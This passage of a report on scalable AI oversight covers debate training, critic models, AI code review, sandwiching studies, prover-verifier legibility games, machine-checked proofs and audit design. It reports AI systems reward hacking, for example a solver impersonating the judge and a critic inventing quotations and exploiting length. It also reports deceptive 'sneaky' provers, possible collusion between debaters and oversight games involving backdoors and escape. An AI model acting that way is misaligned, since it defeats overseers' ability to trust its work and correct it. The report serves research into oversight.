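3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of the eight verdicts in its favor. The critic gets 1 − r. If six verdicts favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, is trained as both the solver and the critic. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. The judge can solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon surpasses it.

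Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the solver against the judge alone, and with rewarding the solver for matching the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers, which is only two percentage points. It mattered more once accuracy had peaked. With further training, accuracy fell without a critic even as the reward kept rising, whereas with one it stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. A developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

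The solver that trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

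Some of the stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues trained the debate version at a quarter of the learning rate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver, which could delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing. Slower learning less obviously explains the higher peak. But there were only four debate runs and three without a critic, and the statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

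#### Keeping the critic short

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

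Reading 150 words takes about 40 seconds at normal speed, so a hurried human could read these critiques too. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues regard the limit as a compromise and believe that, with current models, the critic will exploit the judge unless some rule prevents it.

Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. Its instructions in most runs told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for doing so and by late training rarely did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, quibbled over the wording of problems, and used bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept much of this, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. A false objection does little harm if the solver still learns to write solutions that survive it. False objections would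 be a bigger concern for an overseer who wanted to read the critiques.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain the critic's dishonesty. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic may therefore identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change, which limits how much any critic can contribute.

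#### An even weaker judge

In a further test, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and also letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

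The arguments in these debates were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver resorted to accusations and capital letters in its rebuttals. Surprisingly, these exchanges still improved the judge's verdicts, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

They also found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do. Reward based on true answers was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, while reward from the judge differed less between the two. Their tentative explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same for every problem, while mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds. Training on a few problems where the judge can be fooled could therefore affect a system's behavior on many others.

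Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### Other attempts to train debaters

Kenton and colleagues report that another team, which trained debaters on mathematics at around the same time, had a more troubling result. As the team's solver became more accurate, reward hacking grew worse because the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the team's model could already solve most of its easier problems and that the team limited how long the model could reason. Those differences might explain the contrast, but nobody has tested them separately.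 Both experiments show that a solver can improve while its critic behaves badly.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained systems to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but report that the debaters' incentives were still misaligned.

In the earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, because the original agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Accuracy did not improve in this way when they trained a lone adviser to persuade the judge, a setup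 called consultancy.

Much of debate's advantage in that experiment came from the judge hearing both sides. Having the judge read two advisers who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. But accuracy in this condition did not rise as the advisers became more persuasive.

#### Whether the critic needs training

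Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver, because fixed critics did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise in 2026 using a substitute for training that needs less compute. It generated 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated which solutions a system would favor if it selected for the judge's approval.

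On a set of programming questions, selecting solutions only by the judge's approval raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed accuracy further.

If that result holds up, developers could get most of the benefit from an untrained critic, which would be simpler and would avoid teaching a system to mislead judges. But the evidence is limited, because the main experiments covered only 28 questions, the critics could not reason before writing, and the method could not detect small gains. Selecting among 50 answers can also only find tricks that already appear in them, whereas long training can gradually develop new ones. A fixed critic might therefore withstand selection but fail under long training.

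### How far behind the judge can be

A critic helps a judge only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, and only if the judge checks what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found both conditions in a study of AI judges as a source of training rewards. The study paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree.

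Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally. In those pairs, the false positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy, while judges rejected about as many right answers. Reducing false positives matters more in training, because approving a mistake teaches the system to repeat it, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

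In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and debate had no effect. These judges also checked answers themselves less often when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts reviewed in one pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Instead, it summarized what the critic had said. Carro and colleagues found that a small AI judge even became less accurate after reading debates.

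Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals changed few verdicts. Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so rebuttals might still matter in training, as they did with Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge. The practical advice for developers is to measure beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. A later update by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability for debate to help.

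Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had already found signs of such a threshold. Their debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their four judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the weakest judge and the one equal to the debaters both did better answering alone than after a debate, and the two in between gained little or nothing. Debate helped more clearly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but judges still did best when they read the text themselves.

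In the same study, an adviser chose which answer to defend, as an AI system in use would. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. But judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones, so rewards from these judges would have reinforced its mistakes along with its correct answers. With an opponent present, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

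In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They rated each model's skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They measured general ability using ratings from a public chatbot ranking.

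Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability. The overseer may use a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one, but every link has to hold. Four links that each hold 85% of the time all hold together only 52% of the time. With the best number of links for each game, the results were:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
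|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate did much better because better judges picked the right side more often, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better. The overseer's chances fell further when the gap in ability was larger.

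The percentages depend heavily on the games chosen. The models were also prompted to play their parts, not trained to win, and long training against the judge could make debaters much harder to judge. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could cooperate to fool the judge, so they would start debate training early, before systems become inclined to collude.

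## Critiques, readable solutions and machine-checked proofs

An AI critic's false objections may do little harm in training, but each one takes up a human reviewer's time. Its critiques are still worth reading if they lead reviewers to real errors they would have missed. Developers can also reduce the work of checking by training AI systems to write solutions that are easier to follow. For some work, they can have the agent write a proof that a computer program checks.

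### Pointing reviewers to errors

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI in which people looked for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, ranked by how helpful the model expected each to be. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Reviewers found these flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques.

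Reviewers found 0.96 valid flaws per summary with the critiques and 0.62 without them. There was no time limit, and reviewers took about as long either way, so they found roughly 55% more valid flaws per hour with the critiques. Even with the critiques, they missed more than half of the planted flaws. The critiques did not make reviewers noticeably less accurate. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections valid, compared with 73% for reviewers who worked alone.

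Two years later, OpenAI tried the method on code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers used these known bugs to train and test a critic called CriticGPT.

In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only in the folder /safedir. The function checked that the file's location began with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check, and that a link could lead out of the permitted folder.

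CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know particular software libraries. They also say that some people could surely outperform the critic.

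CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones, and the researchers could adjust this balance by changing how many passages the critic commented on. OpenAI said in its announcement that CriticGPT invented problems less often than ordinary ChatGPT and made fewer trivial complaints.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The people in these teams therefore helped mostly by removing false alarms. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would hardly have raised the catch rate.

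### Code review in daily use

By late 2025, an AI reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was checking every proposed change to the company's internal code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that CriticGPT was unsuitable for this job. The new reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs, while most earlier tools saw only the changed lines. In tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

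The designers chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value on this measure:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later repairs, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If checking takes an hour, the comment saves no time overall even when it is certainly right. But if the bug would take 100 hours to repair later, an hour of checking is worthwhile when the comment has just over a 1% chance of being right. A reviewer that comments only when it is fairly confident therefore works much better for ordinary bugs than for rare disasters.

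An hour is a realistic figure. Maja Trębacz, who helped build the reviewer, said in a 2025 talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that she had at first dismissed some of its comments on her own code and found they were right only after investigating for an hour. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge them for code they did not maintain.

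The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and authors respond to 46% of those comments by changing the code, compared with 53% for changes written by people. These figures don't measure accuracy very well. A developer may ignore a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did, or make a needless change because it is quicker than arguing. The figures also don't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

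OpenAI measured how many known bugs the reviewer found when it had less computing power. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, but its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it could not count bugs that nobody had found.

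The Codex reviewer and programmer are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own review. They check for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in AI-written and human-written code. So far, they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

Trębacz has already seen developers treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe. This is a particular problem for a tool designed to avoid false alarms, because it will sometimes detect a possible bug without reporting it. A review that reports no bugs is therefore weaker evidence that code is safe than developers may assume. OpenAI reports that fewer completed changes now need later bug fixes, but gives no figures.

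There is less evidence about time saved. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) reports that the average time from proposing a change to completing it fell by 58% after the company introduced its own review bot. Much of that time is usually spent waiting, and other factors may have contributed to the drop. The figure does not show that human reviewers spent 58% less time reading or caught as many bugs as before.

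### Sandwiching

A critic can help people find errors they would recognize once someone pointed them out. It is harder to test whether people can oversee a system that knows more than they do, because someone still has to know whether the oversight worked.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well the participants did. The participants stand in for future overseers of systems that no expert can check.

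*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked, then chose one of four answers. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. The other used stories from QuALITY, with five minutes per question.

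| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did much better than either people or the model alone. Participants learned to ask the model for a quotation they could look up in the story, or to restart the conversation and see if it contradicted itself. After each question, they also found out whether they had been right, which real overseers usually don't.

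Only five people did each task, and the researchers excluded the best of each five because that person, working alone, outperformed the model. This kept the model's ability between that of the participants and that of experts, but also removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. Participants became much more confident with the model's help, and some were confidently wrong. When the combined vote of the four remaining participants reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on reading questions.

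### What the people already knew

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed these conversations and offered a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants who sent the chatbot more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The gap was larger when the experiment was repeated. Perhaps people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

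Someone who knows the answers to 43% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest will score 57%, as the participants did alone. The model also scored 57% when asked each question directly. If the person instead accepts the model's answers on the questions they don't know, and the model does equally well on those, their score rises to 76%. That is about what people with the model achieved, and it requires no ability to tell when the model is wrong.

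The calculation doesn't prove that people did this. The model would probably do worse on questions that people find hard. Hard questions may also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if questioning the model helped. The reanalysis found no such pattern in the reading task, where the gain was just as large. But if the explanation is even partly right, some of the benefit will disappear as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

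Recchia and colleagues then tested people who had little knowledge to contribute, asking 192 participants about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions with two possible answers, and the chatbot's direct answer was right for exactly three of them. Participants spent about seven minutes per question and used the questioning methods that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues. They were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's direct answer.

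In the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong, participants got the right answer 72 times. In 40 of those 72 cases, they did so by drawing out contradictions or piecing facts together, and in another 20 the chatbot had changed its answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that participants were also wrong in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was right. Looking for contradictions would work even less well against a system whose mistakes or lies were consistent.

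Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. Reading them did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but these participants were right more often than the others when the chatbot was wrong.

#### Twenty minutes of research

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and had about 20 minutes per question to search the internet. They first saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's list of points to check. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to help.

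After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms those may come to trust its conclusion too. The effect appeared even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer.

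A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but the result suggests that an overseer should form an opinion before reading the agent's conclusion. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues similarly reported that they preferred to ask for facts and definitions first so that a wrong answer would not influence them.

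These experiments are compatible with the results for critics. Saunders and colleagues gave people specific objections to a text they could read, while Recchia and colleagues gave people a confident answer to a question outside their knowledge. An overseer with little time will probably get more from an AI that points to a possible error than from one that explains why the work is right.

### Training for legibility

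Reviewers can also check work faster if the agent writes it clearly. Training can reduce legibility, which is how easily a limited checker can tell correct work from incorrect work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

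To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller model called a verifier, which scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is a single model that plays two roles. As the helpful prover, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it tries to write incorrect solutions that do the same. Each round works as follows:

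1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers to tell it which are which.
2. They train the prover against this verifier in both roles.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The sneaky prover finds the verifier's weaknesses, and the next verifier learns to resist them. The helpful prover must then write solutions that this stricter verifier can follow.

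The game is meant to have two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover always produces a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, while one that accepted everything would let all the sneaky solutions through. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game, which real models can only approximate, has both properties at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

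In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. In one problem, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The prover added up the areas correctly but then wrote that 1,150 divided by 400 is 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of its solution followed correctly from that error, so the two people bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

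One version of the reward gave no credit to the helpful prover for a wrong answer or to the sneaky prover for a right one, however convincing the solution. The two roles then quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. A reward that put more weight on convincing the verifier worked better.

The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. When it had used only a ten-thousandth, training with the method became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

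#### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written for a small AI model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and warned them that they might not have time to read everything. The researchers collected almost 16,000 judgments.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training progressed. By the end, it solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to check. Solutions from the model rewarded only for right answers became harder to judge, and people took longer to judge them correctly.

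This is some of the most direct evidence that training can help a hurried human reviewer. But the incorrect solutions in the main test were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. Evidence about people facing the sneaky prover comes from a smaller pilot. Its ten participants had a minute per solution and became less accurate in later rounds. They always saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed. The main test shows that people could check a cooperative system more easily, but it does not show that they could resist a deceptive one.

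The problems were also short, and they had known answers, which the training requires. It is unclear whether a system trained this way would write more legibly about subjects where nobody can supply the answers.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. At those rates, a developer who wanted readable solutions would have to accept about twice as many wrong answers.

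One likely cause is that the prover used the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. People often solve a problem in messy notes and then write a clean version for someone else. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that AI systems could do the same, and Kim and Lee tested the idea.

They first trained a model, the solver, only to get right answers, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator saw the true answer, so that it could avoid giving it, and had to make a wrong answer convincing. The verifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

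| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. However, the comparison may exaggerate how much the separation helped, because the prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models and did not test the translations on people. The translations generally became shorter and better structured, but nobody has shown that a person with 45 seconds would judge them more accurately.

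When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator still has to present the solver's answer, so the overseer depends on the verifier or a person to notice the error. The translation also need not describe how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable in mathematics, where a valid argument establishes the answer however it was found. It is riskier for a computer program, because a clear explanation might describe most of the program accurately but omit one harmful line, which would still run.

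### Proofs that a program checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean, avoids this problem by checking the work itself. It is a program that reads mathematics written in a precise formal language. Its core, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

The kernel is close to the perfectly sound verifier that the prover-verifier game is meant to produce. A persuasive style has no effect on it, and it checks the last step as strictly as the first, so an overseer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Debate theorists recommend proof checkers because one bad step can ruin a long proof and debaters may be unable to find it.

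In 2026, AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of two famously difficult theorems. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. At ten minutes a page, reading it once would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Axiom reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the computer-checked version in 24 days, and that the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

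#### What a person must still read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement. Someone still has to read that statement, along with the definitions it uses, to judge whether it is the one people care about.

For Fermat's Last Theorem this takes little time. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader has to check this one line and the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. The proof uses far more advanced concepts, but the reader doesn't need to check their definitions. If the agents had defined one of those concepts wrongly and the kernel still accepted the proof, the theorem would still be true.

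Mistakes in the statement itself are more dangerous. The kernel exposes some of them, because a false statement has no proof, but others make the statement easier to prove.

| Mistake in the formal statement | Consequence | Can a proof pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It allows a to be zero | The statement is false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ | No |
| It covers only values of n divisible by 4 | The statement is true but much weaker, and Fermat himself could prove it | Yes |
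| It requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2 | No such n exists, so the statement is true but says nothing | Yes |

The classification of finite simple groups takes much longer to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem says each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, so a reader must check the definition of every family and every exception. A definition that is too narrow and leaves out a real group makes the theorem false, so the proof should fail. But the kernel will accept a proof that relies on too broad a definition, which makes the theorem easier to prove. Checking these definitions requires an expert but is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

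Formal languages also have conventions that can mislead a casual reader. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because natural numbers can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These rules are harmless if the reader knows them, but they can make a familiar-looking formula mean something else.

The reader should also check what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors add new assumptions or leave a placeholder for a missing part of a proof, and it can list every assumption a finished proof depends on. A bug in the kernel could also cause it to accept an invalid proof. But kernels are small enough for experts to examine closely, and a second, independently written checker can test the same proof.

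An agent that earns a reward when the kernel accepts its proof has a reason to choose an easy statement. The safest arrangement is for the overseer to write or approve the statement and its definitions before the agent begins, then confirm that the agent has not changed them. The overseer's work then depends on the length of the statement, not the length of the proof.

### Work without a specification

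To prove that a program is correct, someone must first write a specification, an exact description of what the program should do. Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent has to prove that its program sorts a list of names, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same names as the input.

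The function that ChatGPT wrote for the /safedir folder has a similar problem. The faulty function would satisfy a specification that only required the file's location to begin with "/safedir". A better specification would require the file to actually be inside the folder, but then it would have to describe how the computer handles links. Whoever writes the specification needs to think of links in advance, and someone who had thought of them might not have made the mistake.

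For larger programs, a complete specification may be as long and as hard to check as the program itself. People also leave much of what they want unstated. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug usually expects it to leave everything else working, keep the program fast and avoid opening security holes. Trębacz and colleagues found that their AI reviewer had to guess at developers' intentions for this reason. A proof checker can't do this, because it only checks the program against the written specification.

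Other work depends on facts about the world or on judgments that people dispute. No formal definition settles whether a medical summary includes everything a doctor needs or whether a company's strategy is wise. A proof can show that a bridge will hold a certain load if its steel has a certain strength, but someone still has to test the steel.

People can specify parts of many tasks. An agent that writes a payment system could prove that the system never charges a customer twice for one order, and human reviewers could then skip the code that prevents double charges. The reviewers would still have to decide whether the refund rules are fair and whether customers can understand the bill.

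## Choosing what to review

Proof checkers can take over some of the work, but they usually leave more than people have time to review, so overseers have to choose. An overseer can audit items at random, use an automatic filter to flag decisions that look risky, or wait for complaints from the people the work affects.

### Random audits

An audit is a thorough check of a selected part of the agent's work. If the agent can't predict which items the overseer will select, the threat of an audit can improve even the items that nobody checks.

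Suppose the agent can do an item properly or badly, and doing it badly brings an extra gain g, such as saved effort. The overseer audits each item with probability p and has a catch rate of d, so the chance of catching any given bad item is pd. If the overseer catches it, the agent loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. On average, a bad item brings the agent:

(1 − pd)g − pdF

Bad work doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means g ≤ pd(g + F). Solving for p gives the deterrence condition:

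p ≥ g / (d(g + F))

Suppose g = 1 and F = 9, so pd must be at least 0.1. The agent delivers 100 items and the overseer has 60 minutes, which is enough to glance at every item for 36 seconds or audit six items for ten minutes each.

| Use of the hour | p | d | pd | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glance at all 100 items | 1 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 6.4 |
| A ten-minute audit of 6 items | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 17.5 |

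Unlike the audits, the glances deter bad work. These numbers are only illustrative. The 0.136 is the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and the 0.9 is a guess at the rate ten minutes of review would achieve.

The overseer should compare catch rates per minute. In a fixed hour, doubling the time per item halves the number of items, so a longer look is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the catch rate. The glances have a catch rate of 23% per minute, and the audits have a rate of 9%. Auditing 20 items for three minutes each would match the glances if the catch rate were 68%.

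Glances lose their advantage when flaws are hard to see. At a catch rate of 5%, they would do slightly worse than the six audits, and neither would deter the agent. If glances catch nothing, as with a subtle statistical error, only audits can deter it, though with F = 9 the overseer would need 12 audits, which would take two hours. An agent that knows what a glance reveals can also choose flaws that a glance would miss. The relevant catch rate is therefore the rate for flaws the agent would choose, which may be far below the average.

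*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output. This would show whether a ten-minute review catches more of them per minute than a 36-second review.

#### When an audit is certain

Auditing everything does not eliminate bad work if the audits miss much of it or the penalties are mild. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. Before construction, officials in randomly selected villages learned that government auditors would certainly come, whereas the usual chance was about 4%.

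Engineers measured theft by digging samples from the finished roads, estimating the actual cost of the materials and labor, and comparing it with the village's accounts. Guaranteed audits reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which rarely proved that anyone had stolen money. Prosecutions were rare, but auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, which could shame the people responsible.

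Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives. Olken sees this as a sign that the officials replaced one form of corruption with another.

### Where to aim audits

Under random selection, most audits go to work that is probably fine. In Gujarat, India, researchers worked with the environmental regulator on an experiment with 960 heavily polluting plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 of them received extra inspections that the regulator could not direct toward the plants it suspected.

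Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that doubling the rate of inspection by adding random inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own choices did. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor.

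An overseer of AI agents could likewise audit more of the work that involves payments or security. Some random audits are still useful, because an overseer who looks only where problems seem likely will not notice when they start to appear elsewhere.

#### Letting the agent's report trigger the audit

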